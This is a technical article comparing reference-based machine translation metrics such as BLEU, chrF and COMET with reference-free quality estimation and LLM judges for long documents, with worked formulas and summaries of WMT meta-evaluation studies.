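# Scoring long translated documents: the limits of BLEU and chrF, and the case for reference-free quality estimation

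## How translations are scored with and without a reference

Developers of machine translation systems need to know whether a new version beats the old one, and buyers need to know which of several products is best. Professional translators who read the output give the most trusted answer, but they are slow and expensive. For more than twenty years, the field has therefore relied on automatic metrics, which are programs that give a translation a numerical score.

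Most older metrics score a system's output by comparing it with a reference, which is a translation of the same text, normally by a human. Quality estimation (QE) scores the output using only the source text. Researchers developed both approaches mainly on test sets of single sentences. Current systems translate whole chapters at once, and researchers disagree about whether comparison with a reference still measures quality at that length, and whether QE measures it better.

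The word "reference" now also covers translations that began as machine output. The main testing ground for metrics is WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, whose shared tasks test both translation systems and metrics against human ratings. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional translators wrote the references for the 2025 test from scratch. For the 2026 test, WMT (2026) announced references that come from corrected machine output or from synthetic generation and selection. A reference that began as one system's output presumably shares more wording with that system's translations than with those of its rivals.

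Raters and metrics score translations segment by segment. A segment was a sentence in older test sets but is often a paragraph or more in recent ones.

### Counting shared words: BLEU

Papineni and colleagues at IBM published BLEU in 2002. It counts n-grams, which for BLEU are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the program lists the n-grams in the output and works out what share of them also occur in the reference. That share is the precision pₙ:

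pₙ = (n-grams in the output that match the reference, clipped) / (all n-grams in the output)

"Clipped" means that an n-gram counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without this rule, the output "the the the the the" would have a one-word precision of 1 against any reference that contains "the". If the reference contains "the" once, clipping reduces the precision to 1/5.

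BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and exp(1 − r/c) if c < r

Here c is the number of words in the output and r the number in the reference. Without the penalty, short output would have an advantage, because a system that translated only the easy half of each sentence could score very well on precision.

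Suppose the reference is "she left the house at dawn" (6 words) and a system produces "she left the house early" (5 words). Four of the five output words match, so p₁ = 4/5. Three of the four word pairs match (p₂ = 3/4), two of the three triples (p₃ = 2/3), and one of the two runs of four words (p₄ = 1/2). The product of the four is 1/5, and its fourth root is 0.669. The output is one word short, so BP = exp(1 − 6/5) = 0.819. BLEU is 0.669 × 0.819 = 0.548, or 54.8 on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

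### Counting shared characters: chrF

Popović proposed chrF in 2015. It applies the same idea to characters, with n from 1 to 6, and it replaces the brevity penalty with recall: the share of the reference's n-grams that turn up in the output. An output that leaves things out has low recall, so no separate penalty is necessary. The formula, as Language Weaver's *chrF (character n-gram F-score)*, a translation vendor's help page, sets out its terms, combines P, the precision averaged over the six values of n, with R, the recall averaged in the same way:

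chrF = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The parameter β sets how much more recall counts than precision. Its usual value is 2, which is why some papers use the name chrF2. Counting characters suits languages with rich inflection, because a wrong ending affects only a few character n-grams and the rest of the word can still match.

For the same sentence, SacreBLEU, the standard program for both scores, drops the spaces by default, leaving 20 characters in the output and 21 in the reference. The first 15, "sheleftthehouse", are identical.

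| n | Matches | n-grams in output | n-grams in reference | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16 | 20 | 21 | 0.800 | 0.762 |
| 2 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 0.789 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 13 | 18 | 19 | 0.722 | 0.684 |
| 4 | 12 | 17 | 18 | 0.706 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 11 | 16 | 17 | 0.688 | 0.647 |
| 6 | 10 | 15 | 16 | 0.667 | 0.625 |

The averages are P = 0.729 and R = 0.689, so chrF is 5 × 0.729 × 0.689 / (4 × 0.729 + 0.689) = 0.697, or 69.7. One of the matches is accidental, because removing the space from "house at" creates the pair "ea", which also occurs in "early".

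If another system produces "she went out at dawn", no run of three words matches the reference, so p₃ and p₄ are zero, which makes the geometric mean zero. SacreBLEU avoids this by crediting half a match at the first empty n and a quarter at the next, which gives a BLEU of 19.4. The chrF score is 29.5. A reader who wanted to know when she left would prefer this translation to the one that scored 54.8 and 69.7. It scores lower because both metrics compare strings, and the second system used different words for leaving the house. Researchers call these string metrics. How often this problem distorts comparisons between real systems is an empirical question.

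### From a sentence to a document

Three procedures for scoring a whole document are in common use, and they can give very different scores for the same text. For example, a reference might have two sentences, "she left the house at dawn" and "nobody heard the door close", while a system moves the sentence break and writes "she left the house" and "at dawn nobody heard the door close". This example ignores capitals and punctuation.

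The simplest procedure is to score each segment and average the scores. Every n-gram in the first segment matches the reference, but the segment is two words short, so its BLEU score equals the brevity penalty, 60.7. The second segment is two words too long and scores 61.5. The mean is 61.1.

Standard BLEU for a test set keeps the segments aligned, so an n-gram can match only within its own segment, but it adds up the match counts and lengths over all segments before computing precision. In the example, the pooled precisions are 9/11, 7/9, 5/7 and 3/5. The first segment is too short and the second too long, but the output and reference both total 11 words, so no brevity penalty applies and the score is 72.3. chrF pools its counts in the same way.

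Document-level BLEU, or d-BLEU, treats the whole document as one string, so n-grams can match anywhere in it. In the example, the two strings are identical and d-BLEU is 100. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, credit the method to a 2020 paper by Liu and colleagues. d-BLEU can score a system that merges or splits sentences without any alignment, whereas the other two procedures first require matching output sentences to reference sentences. But the score ignores where in the document a phrase appears, and a longer document gives an n-gram more places to match by chance.

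Papers do not always make clear which of these numbers they report. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) note in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* that a system's BLEU or chrF score is not the average of its segment scores. They use that average anyway for simplicity, and believe that recent WMT metrics tasks did too. The BLEU that researchers test against human ratings may therefore differ from the BLEU that developers report.

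### Learned metrics, quality estimation and LLM judges

A learned metric is a neural model trained on past human ratings to predict how humans would rate a new translation. A well-known example, COMET-22, takes in the source, the output and the reference. According to Lavie and colleagues, it was trained on ratings from the WMT tasks of 2017 to 2019 and one further corpus. Because it has learned from ratings, such a model can in principle give credit for "went out" where the reference has "left the house". Its scores also depend on what was in those ratings, and Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that trained metrics are sensitive to a change of domain, such as a move to a kind of text they weren't trained on.

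Quality estimation (QE) scores a translation from the source and the output alone. CometKiwi, the QE counterpart of COMET-22, was trained on the same human ratings but takes no reference as input. QE can therefore be used at the moment of translation, when no reference can exist, and in languages for which nobody has paid for one. Two of the sixteen language pairs in the 2025 WMT task, English to Italian and English to Maasai, had no references in the test data, so no reference-based metric could score them.

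An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score a translation or mark its errors. It needs no training on ratings. *AutoMQM*, the method in *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023), has the model list errors as a human expert would, then converts the list into a score using the experts' own weights. By 2025, several teams at WMT were using commercial models as judges. One of their systems, GEMBA-V2, runs on GPT-4.1 mini and needs no reference. *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, uses a single prompt to get scores, error marks and a corrected translation from open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

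The categories overlap. An LLM judge that sees no reference performs quality estimation, and some of the 2025 entries were LLMs trained on human ratings, which makes them learned metrics too.

### How humans rate a translation

Every claim about a metric's accuracy rests on human ratings, and the way of collecting them has changed several times. Until recently, WMT asked raters for a single number per segment. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) showed that this method can produce badly wrong rankings. Professional translators re-rated ten English–German and ten Chinese–English translations from the 2020 conference using a more careful procedure, and the rankings changed. One human translation into German rose from last of the ten to third, behind only the two other human translations.

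Their procedure was a version of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The rater reads the segment with the whole document in view and highlights each error. Each error gets a category, such as accuracy, fluency or terminology, and separately a severity. A major error is a real mistake in translation or grammar, a minor one is an imperfection, and a neutral mark records a matter of taste. Raters mark at most five errors per segment, the worst five if there are more. A fixed table then turns the marks into a score:

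| Error | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Non-translation (the segment is too garbled to mark) | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Neutral | 0 |

A segment with one major error, two minor ones and a misplaced comma that does not affect the meaning scores 5 + 2 + 0.1 = 7.1. Zero is perfect and 25 is the worst possible score. The final score is the average over raters (three in this study). Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of 5 for a major error after testing weights from 1 to 10 on resampled data. They found that 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking of systems and the ability to tell them apart.

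MQM needs trained experts, and many languages have few of them. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Error Span Annotation* that annotating a segment with MQM can cost up to about ten times as much as giving it a plain score. In their alternative, Error Span Annotation (ESA), raters still highlight errors but don't classify them by type. They mark each error as minor or major, use a special tag for anything missing from the translation, and then score the segment from 0 to 100 with the marks still visible.

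ESA uses the rater's own score instead of computing one from the marked errors, as MQM does. Kocmi and colleagues chose this because a count of errors grows with the text. Two major errors give −10 (they write penalties as negative numbers), but if the same passage and its translation are repeated, the score falls to −20 although the quality is the same. This matters a good deal when paragraphs vary in length. One mistake can also be marked in several places. A German system that picked the wrong verb for "enter" also got the auxiliary verb wrong, and the rater marked both words.

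In a test of ESA, raters scored 12 systems and one human translation from English into German. ESA and a new round of MQM each put 74 of the 78 pairs of systems (94.9%) in the same order as WMT's original MQM ratings. Plain scores did clearly worse. Even the human MQM standard varied widely in its details, as the new raters marked 0.53 errors per segment and the original raters marked 3.37.

The 2026 version, contrastive ESA, shows the rater several translations of the same document side by side. Raters score in steps of 5, and each band of scores has a description. A score of 85 to 100 means the translation needs little or no proofreading, and 0 to 20 means it would have to be translated again. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, found that showing three translations at a time worked best. The average time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and raters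 agreed more closely with each other. WMT uses these scores as its standard for 2026. ESA scores a document as the mean of its segment scores, and researchers disagree about whether that mean captures anything beyond the individual segments.

### Checking a metric against the human ratings

To validate a metric, researchers take translations of one test set by a dozen or more systems, collect human ratings for all of them, run the metric on the same translations, and measure how well the two sets of numbers agree. They can do this at two levels. Segment-level agreement concerns single passages: given several translations of the same paragraph, does the metric order them as humans do? System-level agreement concerns averages over the whole test set, and so the question of which system is better overall. A metric can do well at one and badly at the other, as in this invented example with two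 systems and three segments:

| | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans, system A | 90 | 60 | 90 | 80 |
| Humans, system B | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| Metric, system A | 60 | 70 | 95 | 75 |
| Metric, system B | 65 | 60 | 70 | 65 |

The metric scores the worse translation higher on segments 1 and 2 but still ranks the systems correctly, because its errors on single segments cancel out in the mean. The same happens with human ratings. When Zouhar and colleagues showed professional translators three translations at once, two translators' scores for the same translation differed by 17 points on average. Even so, ranking the systems from only part of the data gave nearly the same order as ranking them from all of it.

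Lavie and colleagues report that LLM-based raters did best at the system level in the 2025 WMT results, while at the segment level chrF, the character-counting formula from 2015, finished in the top three groups along with two other reference-based baselines. A developer choosing between two systems would therefore draw a different conclusion from these results than an editor looking for the bad paragraphs in one book.

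Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree. Go through every pair of items, count the pairs that both rankings order alike (concordant) and those that they order differently (discordant), and divide the difference by the number of pairs:

tau = (concordant − discordant) / (number of pairs)

Tau runs from −1, a complete reversal, to 1, an identical order. Suppose humans give four systems the scores A 86, B 80, C 79 and D 71. Metric X ranks them A, C, B, D and metric Y ranks them B, A, C, D. X gets one of the six pairs wrong (B and C), and so does Y (A and B), so both have a tau of (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Pairwise accuracy, which WMT used from 2021 to 2023, is the share of pairs in the right order, here 5/6 or 0.83. It carries the same information as tau, since tau = 2 × accuracy − 1.

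But X is better than Y, because X reversed two systems that are one point apart, which the human raters could hardly separate, while Y reversed two that are six points apart. Pairwise accuracy penalizes both errors equally. It is also coarse, because 14 systems form 91 pairs and so allow only 92 possible values. When Thompson and colleagues looked at the 21 metrics in the English–German test of 2022, they found only 11 distinct values, including one shared by five metrics.

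Soft Pairwise Accuracy (SPA) takes into account how certain each comparison is. For each pair of systems i and j, it uses two p-values, one computed from the human scores and one from the metric's scores. Each comes from a permutation test, which randomly swaps or keeps the two systems' scores on each segment, then subtracts j's mean score from i's. The test repeats this 1,000 times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles in which the difference is at least as large as the real one. If i leads by 10 points and only 1% of the shuffles produce a lead that large, p = 0.01, and i is almost certainly better. If i trails by 10 points, p is about 0.99. If the two are level, p is about 0.5.

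SPA compares the human p-value with the metric's p-value for every pair, subtracts the gap from 1, and averages over all pairs. With N systems, and hᵢⱼ and mᵢⱼ for the human and metric p-values:

SPA = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ (1 − |hᵢⱼ − mᵢⱼ|), summed over all pairs i < j

Here are some plausible p-values for the four systems:

| Pair | Humans | Metric X | Metric Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
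| A, C | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| A, D | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B, C | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| B, D | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| C, D | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

For metric X the gaps add up to 0.21, so SPA = 1 − 0.21/6 = 0.965. For metric Y they add up to 1.39, so SPA is 0.768. Most of Y's total comes from the pair A and B, which Y ranks in the wrong order with some confidence. Another 0.43 comes from B and C, where Y ranks the two in the same order as the humans but shows a clear win where the humans found a near tie.

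On the 2022 and 2023 WMT data, SPA separated 31% more pairs of metrics at the usual significance level than pairwise accuracy did, and it was more stable when Thompson and colleagues removed systems from the comparison. The case for SPA rests on these two results because there is no true ranking of metrics to check either measure against. Thompson and colleagues left reference-free metrics out of these comparisons. WMT adopted SPA for its system-level results in 2024 and kept it in 2025.

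Human scores often tie at the segment level, for example when two systems both translate a sentence without error and a rater gives both the top score. *Ties Matter* (2023) therefore proposes a pairwise accuracy that also gives credit when the metric correctly predicts a tie. Neural metrics hardly ever produce two identical scores, so the version WMT uses counts any difference below a metric-specific threshold as a tie. The accuracy compares only translations of the same source segment, because a metric could otherwise earn credit for telling easy passages from hard ones.

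## The case for comparing a translation with a reference

*A Survey on Document-level Neural Machine Translation* (Maruf, Saleh and Haffari, 2019) uses an Urdu example to explain why translation needs context. The sentence says that a woman has had another attack of an illness, but Urdu pronouns do not show gender and the word for "attack" is ambiguous. Google Translate's version at the time was "He had another visit today." The surrounding sentences make clear that the patient is a grandmother with paralysis, so a human translator who has read them will choose the right pronoun and noun. Once that translation exists, a program that cannot process Urdu can compare any number of outputs with it and count "he" and "visit" as mismatches.

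Defenders of references argue first that a reference records how an expert resolved everything the source left open. How useful that record is depends on how much text the QE model is given. A model that scores one sentence at a time cannot identify a patient as a woman when only another sentence shows it, but a model given the whole passage could, as the translator did. If the source mentions a cousin without ever indicating the cousin's sex, the translator may have to guess, and the metric will then penalize every system that guessed differently.

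BLEU and chrF also run quickly on an ordinary computer, and the same output, reference and settings always produce the same score, so results from different years can be compared. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) recalculates BLEU and chrF++ (a variant of chrF that also counts words) for translations from 2023 and 2025 alongside those from 2026, all with one version of SacreBLEU. An LLM judge's scores are hard to reproduce once the company that owns the model withdraws it.

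Anyone can also list the n-grams that matched and see where a score came from. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) did this in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* for Facebook's English–German system, which won WMT's 2019 test. The four-word sequence that matched the reference most often, 28 times, was the German for ", he said." (BLEU counts punctuation marks as words). This example reflects poorly on BLEU, but a neural metric's score would have been much harder to explain.

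For many users, the decisive argument is language coverage. *Adam's Law* (2026) reports BLEU and chrF as well as COMET, which supports only 37 of the paper's 100 languages. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) uses chrF++ as its main metric because neither COMET nor MetricX, a learned metric from Google, had Esperanto in its fine-tuning data, and because Lavie and colleagues had found chrF++ closer to human ratings than BLEU. All four metrics in the Esperanto study put much the same systems at the top and bottom.

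Metrics built for neglected languages can also give misleading scores. In *AFRIDOC-MT*, Alabi, Azime and colleagues (2025) used AfriCOMET, a QE model for African languages, to check new human translations into five of them. They sent every translation that scored below 0.65 back for review and found that a low score did not necessarily mean a poor translation.

### Why more text makes the score steadier

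Papineni and colleagues argued that "quantity leads to quality", meaning that BLEU's errors on individual sentences average out when it adds up its counts over a whole test corpus.

To test this, they took about 500 sentences from 40 Chinese news stories, which three commercial systems and two people translated into English. One person was a native speaker of neither language, and the other was a native speaker of English. They used BLEU to score all five translations against two references. They also scored the corpus in 20 separate blocks of 25 sentences to see how much the score varied from one stretch of text to another.

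| Translator | BLEU, whole corpus | Standard deviation across blocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System 1 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| System 2 | 8.3 | 2.5 |
| System 3 | 9.3 | 2.0 |
| Non-native human | 19.3 | 3.0 |
| Native English speaker | 25.7 | 3.9 |

Systems 2 and 3 were only a point apart, less than the usual variation between blocks, but the difference was statistically significant over all 20 blocks. Even the native speaker scored only 25.7, so the absolute score is a poor guide to quality.

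Twenty judges then rated five translations of each of 50 sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. Ten were native English speakers who judged only how well the English read, and ten were native Chinese speakers living in the United States who could compare the English with the source. The five translators' BLEU scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the first group's average ratings and 0.96 with the second's. BLEU also ranked the translators in the same order when the researchers used a single reference for each story, picked at random from four.

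The statistics behind the argument are simple. The gap that a metric measures between systems A and B is roughly a sum of three terms:

measured gap = true gap in quality + bias + noise

Noise comes from the wording of particular sentences. Its standard deviation is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the gap on one sentence and n is the number of sentences. This is an approximation for BLEU, which pools its counts instead of averaging sentence scores. If s is 20 points, the noise is about 4 points for 25 sentences, 0.9 for 500 and 0.2 for 10,000.

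Adding more text does not reduce bias, which is anything other than quality that makes the metric consistently favor one system, such as a tendency to phrase things as the reference translator does. Suppose system A is better than system B by 2 points but loses 3 points for its more natural wording. As evaluators add text, the measured gap settles at −1 and they become more confident that B is better.

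Freitag and colleagues compared three systems built before LLMs took over translation, and found that BLEU ranked first the one human raters scored lowest. The first system was trained only on human translations. The second was also trained on ordinary German text, which its developers had machine-translated into English to create extra training pairs. In the third, another model rewrote the output to make it sound more natural. Over 1,997 sentences, the raters gave the three systems 84.5, 87.8 and 86.1 out of 100, while their BLEU scores against the standard reference were 39.4, 37.9 and 34.6.

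The original correlation of 0.99 is also less impressive than it looks, because the native speaker's BLEU was almost five times that of the weakest system and nearly any measure would rank those two correctly. Freitag and colleagues make the same point about the 22 systems in the 2019 test, where a metric could get a high correlation just by separating the best systems from the worst.

Relying on one reference is harder to justify for long documents. Papineni and colleagues thought one reference per text was enough, provided that the references did not all come from the same translator. A novel usually has a single translator, whose choices about names, tense and tone recur throughout. A system that makes different but equally good choices loses points each time they come up, so ten thousand sentences from one novel are a less reliable test than ten thousand from many sources.

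### Keeping the reference without exact matching

Learned reference-based metrics use the expert's interpretation of the source without requiring the output to match the expert's wording. COMET starts from XLM-RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on about a hundred languages. The model converts the source, the output and the reference each into a vector, a list of about a thousand numbers that represents the text. COMET then compares the output's vector with the reference's and with the source's, multiplying the two numbers at each position and taking their absolute difference. A small neural network takes in these results, together with the output and reference vectors, and returns one score. "She went out" and "she left the house" share only one word but should have similar vectors, so the difference between them should be small.

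Google built MetricX on mT5, another multilingual language model. MetricX takes the texts as one joined sequence, so it can relate individual words of the output to individual words of the reference before producing a score. The score follows the MQM scale, on which lower is better. Google trained the 2024 version first on plain human ratings and then on a mixture that included MQM ratings, and added artificial examples of bad translations, such as fluent text unrelated to the source. That version can score an output against the source, the reference or both.

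Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, measured how far each kind of metric depends on its reference. They used English–Czech news from WMT's 2020 test and four human translations of it. The first two came from ordinary translation agencies, the third from a high-quality agency and the fourth, the most expensive, from translation scholars. The figures are Kendall's tau with human ratings at the segment level:

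| Reference written by | BLEU | chrF | COMET-22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency 1 | 0.082 | 0.090 | 0.189 |
| Agency 2 | 0.103 | 0.125 | 0.195 |
| High-quality agency | 0.109 | 0.128 | 0.191 |
| Scholars | 0.103 | 0.123 | 0.192 |

All of these are low. A tau of 0.19 means that the metric ordered about 60% of the pairs correctly, and 0.11 means about 55%. But COMET-22's agreement hardly changed with the choice of reference, while BLEU and chrF lost at least a quarter of theirs between the best reference and the worst. The worst reference was largely a corrected version of one competing system's output. With that reference, the 2020 version of COMET scored 0.172, compared with 0.171 for its reference-free counterpart, so the poor reference added practically nothing.

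### Which references work best

Freitag and colleagues used the English–German systems of 2019 to test the usual assumption that the best translation makes the best reference. They suspected that translationese was distorting the scores. Translationese is the traces that a source language leaves in a translation, such as English word order in a German sentence. Machine output tends to have the same traces, so a reference written in translationese raises the scores of the most literal systems.

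The researchers commissioned a second professional translation of the test set, then asked other linguists to paraphrase both it and the original reference. The linguists changed very little in a trial run on 100 sentences, so the researchers told them to change as much as they could while keeping the meaning. For example, the first translator's German version of one headline meant "The bells of St. Martin fall silent, as churches in Harlem have problems", and one German paraphrase of it meant "The problems in Harlem's churches make the bells of St. Martin fall silent". Human raters scored every reference for accuracy, and the researchers then computed BLEU for all 22 systems against each one.

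| Reference | Human rating (0–100) | Kendall's tau, BLEU against humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 85.3 | 0.72 |
| New translation | 86.7 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrase of the original | 81.8 | 0.79 |
| Paraphrase of the new translation | 80.8 | 0.77 |
| Best-rated of the four for each sentence | 95.3 | 0.79 |

The paraphrase of the original reference was among the lowest-rated references but did as well as the composite, which was rated 95.3. The rise in tau from 0.72 to 0.79 means that BLEU ordered about eight more of the 231 pairs of systems correctly. The effect was larger among the best systems. Facebook's system, which human raters put first, came sixth of the top seven with the original reference and first with the paraphrase. On the 2018 test, tau rose from 0.75 to 0.91 for BLEU and from 0.76 to 0.82 for chrF. With the paraphrase, BLEU also correctly ordered the three systems it had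 misranked.

This is good evidence that the reference can be as much at fault as the metric, though it comes from one language pair and from systems that are now outdated. Freitag and colleagues also suspect that raters find literal translations easier to judge, which may be why the paraphrases got lower ratings.

The scholars' translation in Zouhar and Bojar's test seems to show the opposite. It also avoided translationese, but it was a slightly worse reference for BLEU than the agency's. The two results may be compatible, because BLEU against the paraphrase was about 15 for the top systems, down from about 44, and so few matches make the score for any one sentence very noisy. Scoring a system over 1,997 sentences averages out that noise and keeps the benefit of lower bias, but the noise remains in segment-level agreement, which is what Zouhar and Bojar measured.

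Another remedy is to use several references. BLEU then counts an n-gram up to the largest number of times it occurs in any one reference, and bases the brevity penalty on the reference closest in length to the translation. "She went out at dawn" scored 19.4 against "she left the house at dawn". Adding a second reference, "she went out at daybreak", raises the n-gram precisions to 5/5, 4/4, 2/3 and 1/2, and BLEU to 76.0.

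Such gains do not necessarily help to rank systems. In the 2019 test, BLEU's tau was 0.75 with all four references, below the 0.79 from the single paraphrase. Freitag and colleagues explain that ordinary translations share the same translationese, and that the standard references already supply most of the few matches with the paraphrases. Zouhar and Bojar did find a benefit at the segment level. When they scored each segment separately against all four translations and averaged the results, the mean tau over six metrics was 0.166, compared with 0.154 for the best single reference. Taking the highest score worked almost as well, and most of the gain came from the first seven references. Here too, extra references seem to reduce noise far more than bias. In *Uncertainty-Aware Machine Translation Evaluation* (2021), combining three references likewise narrowed a learned metric's confidence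 intervals.

Collecting several references is too expensive for most books. Alabi and colleagues paid translators $1,250 for 2,500 sentences. At that rate, seven references for a novel of 8,000 sentences would cost $28,000.

### References in recent work on long documents

Researchers who still reported BLEU or chrF on long documents in 2025 and 2026 gave several reasons. Alabi and colleagues scored whole health and technology articles with d-BLEU and its chrF equivalent, d-chrF, because too little data existed to try learned metrics on documents in African languages. They put d-chrF in their main results because it better handles languages whose words take many forms. They also tried GPT-4o as a judge and found it generally unreliable for these languages, whereas the string metrics and human raters both gave higher scores to documents translated sentence by sentence. Kim and colleagues included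 d-BLEU in their 2026 tests because most discourse metrics do not support Korean. *ACADATA* (2025) scores academic texts with d-BLEU alongside COMET, CometKiwi and BlonDe, a discourse metric that works only for translation into English.

Others use BLEU to detect large losses of content. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) rely mainly on a reference-free LLM judge for literary texts because they consider reference-based metrics brittle when wording and style vary. They add d-BLEU to catch omissions. If a system dropped half a chapter, the brevity penalty alone would multiply its score by 0.37. The two measures differ on finer distinctions. GPT-5.2 scored higher than GPT-4o with the judge (90.0 to 86.4) but lower on d-BLEU (35.9 to 37.2).

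Papers also still report BLEU as a main result. *Doc2FRC* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a gain in d-BLEU on TED talks as evidence that its method beats earlier document translation systems. Its results on Chinese web novels show the risk of relying on d-BLEU. A 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on whole documents, got a d-BLEU of 26.4 against 22.9 for GPT-4.1, but an LLM judge gave it 84.0 against GPT-4.1's 94.3. The small model's training data included novels from the same collection as the test, so it had presumably learned the phrasing of the translators who wrote the references.

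Several other teams still compare translations with a reference but no longer use BLEU. In *LOONG*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report COMET, a document-level version of it and an LLM judge in their main results. However, COMET and related metrics cannot take a whole book as input. *North Small Translate* (2026) had its model translate a text of about 9,900 words in one go, then split the result into 85 segments, scored each against its reference with the learned metric xCOMET-XL and averaged the scores.

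*Index-Translate* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) scores translations of passages up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Its program matches blocks of the output to blocks of the source, scores each matched block with COMET against its reference, and gives zero to any block without a match, so missing text lowers the score directly. On one set of Chinese novels, the score of the model Qwen3.8 Flash fell from 0.797 at 4,000 tokens to 0.494 at 64,000. A model produced the Chinese references for the English books in the same benchmark.

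## The case for judging a translation without a reference

People mostly use machine translation for texts that nobody has translated yet. A new novel has no reference translation, and a publisher that paid for one to score the machine's version would no longer need the machine's version. At the rate that Alabi and colleagues paid, a reference for a novel of 8,000 sentences would cost $4,000. A reference-based metric can compare systems on a test set, but the publisher cannot use it to check whether the translation of its own novel is good.

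Agrawal, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Reference-Free Peer Evaluation for Machine Translation*, add that the expense keeps test sets small and limits them to a few kinds of text. They also question whether a reference makes a metric's job much easier. The metric must still work out whether the output and the reference mean the same thing. That is easy when the output is badly wrong, but good systems make subtle errors, and finding those by comparing the output with a reference may be about as hard as finding them by comparing it with the source.

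Advocates of QE also argue that a long translation drifts away from any single reference as its choices accumulate. Length alone does not lower the expected agreement with a reference, but when choices depend on each other, agreement can vary widely between equally good translations. Suppose a good system agrees with the translator at 70% of the places where several wordings would do. If a chapter has 1,000 such places and each is a separate choice, the share of matches stays close to 70%, with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3/1000), or 1.4 percentage points. But choices in a book depend on each other. A translator into German must decide whether two characters call each other "du" or "Sie", and that decision affects the pronouns and verbs in all their conversations. If 20 decisions settle 50 places each, the standard deviation is √(0.7 × 0.3/20), or about 10 percentage points, so two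 equally good translations could easily differ by 15 percentage points.

A QE model also works from the same texts as the professional raters whose ratings it predicts. The MQM raters at WMT compare the output with the source and have no reference.

Finally, QE can run while a translation is still in production, so a program can score each paragraph as soon as it is translated and send the doubtful ones to an editor. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes an LLM judge built for this kind of triage, which separates segments with errors from those without. To reduce token use, the judge outputs only a score, without listing errors or giving reasons, and receives up to 20 segments at a time. Scoring the whole 2026 WMT test set took 68 million input tokens and 11 million output tokens.

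### From confidence estimation to model probabilities

Researchers were predicting the quality of machine output without references long before LLMs. Agrawal and colleagues cite a 2004 paper by Blatz and colleagues on confidence estimation, which predicts whether output is good enough for some later use. Such a predictor usually learns from human judgments and can also use the translation system's internal workings. An evaluator who compares rival products has no access to their internal workings and needs a score that depends only on the texts.

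In 2020, Thompson and Post used a separate translation model as the evaluator. Their model, Prism, had learned from about 100 million sentence pairs in 39 languages. A translation model produces text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. To score another system's translation, the program looks up the probability of each token that the translation actually contains and averages the logarithms:

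score = (1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

Here x is the source and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the translation. If the five words of "she went out at dawn" have the probabilities 0.6, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the score is −0.33. If a mistranslation replaces the second word with one that has a probability of 0.01, and the other probabilities stay the same, the score drops to −1.11.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the method on the 18 language pairs in WMT's 2019 data by correlating the scores of whole systems with human ratings. The average correlation was 0.911 for BLEU, 0.933 for chrF and 0.858 for their own copy of Prism. A version with twice as many parameters and better ways of combining the probabilities roughly matched BLEU.

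They also raise the objection that a model able to recognize the best translation could simply be used to translate. One answer is that the evaluator may be too large or too slow for everyday use. Another is that it may evaluate better than it translates. In their experiments, its own translations were average or worse by BLEU in most languages, yet its rankings of other systems agreed with human raters about as well as BLEU's did. They also checked whether it favored systems that resembled it and found no evidence that it did.

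The method still has a milder form of the problem it was meant to solve. It scores a translation by how likely the evaluator was to produce the same words, so an excellent but unusual phrasing loses points. Later designs instead predict how a human would rate the translation.

### An encoder trained on ratings: CometKiwi

*CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that first joins the translation and the source into one sequence. A pretrained network, the encoder, then converts each token into a vector of numbers. COMET, the reference-based metric, encodes each text separately and compares the results. Because CometKiwi's encoder processes both texts together, the vector for a German word can already reflect the English word it translates, or the lack of one.

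An encoder has many layers (24 or 32 in the versions that Rei and colleagues tried), and every layer produces its own set of vectors, Hₗ. CometKiwi takes a weighted average of them:

H = λ × Σ βₗHₗ, where every βₗ ≥ 0 and the βₗ add up to 1

Training determines λ and the weights, and it can set a weight to exactly zero, which discards that layer. Pooling then reduces hundreds of vectors to one. CometKiwi keeps only the vector of the first token, a marker that the software puts in front of the text. The encoder lets that vector draw on the entire sequence. A small two-layer network converts the vector into a score, ŷ.

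During training, the program compares ŷ with the human rating y and adjusts the model to reduce the loss:

loss = ½ (y − ŷ)²

A squared loss trains the model to predict the average rating. If raters score a certain kind of translation 90 half the time and 50 the other half, the prediction with the lowest loss is 70. Some versions also learned to label each word as correct or wrong, but the score comes without an explanation.

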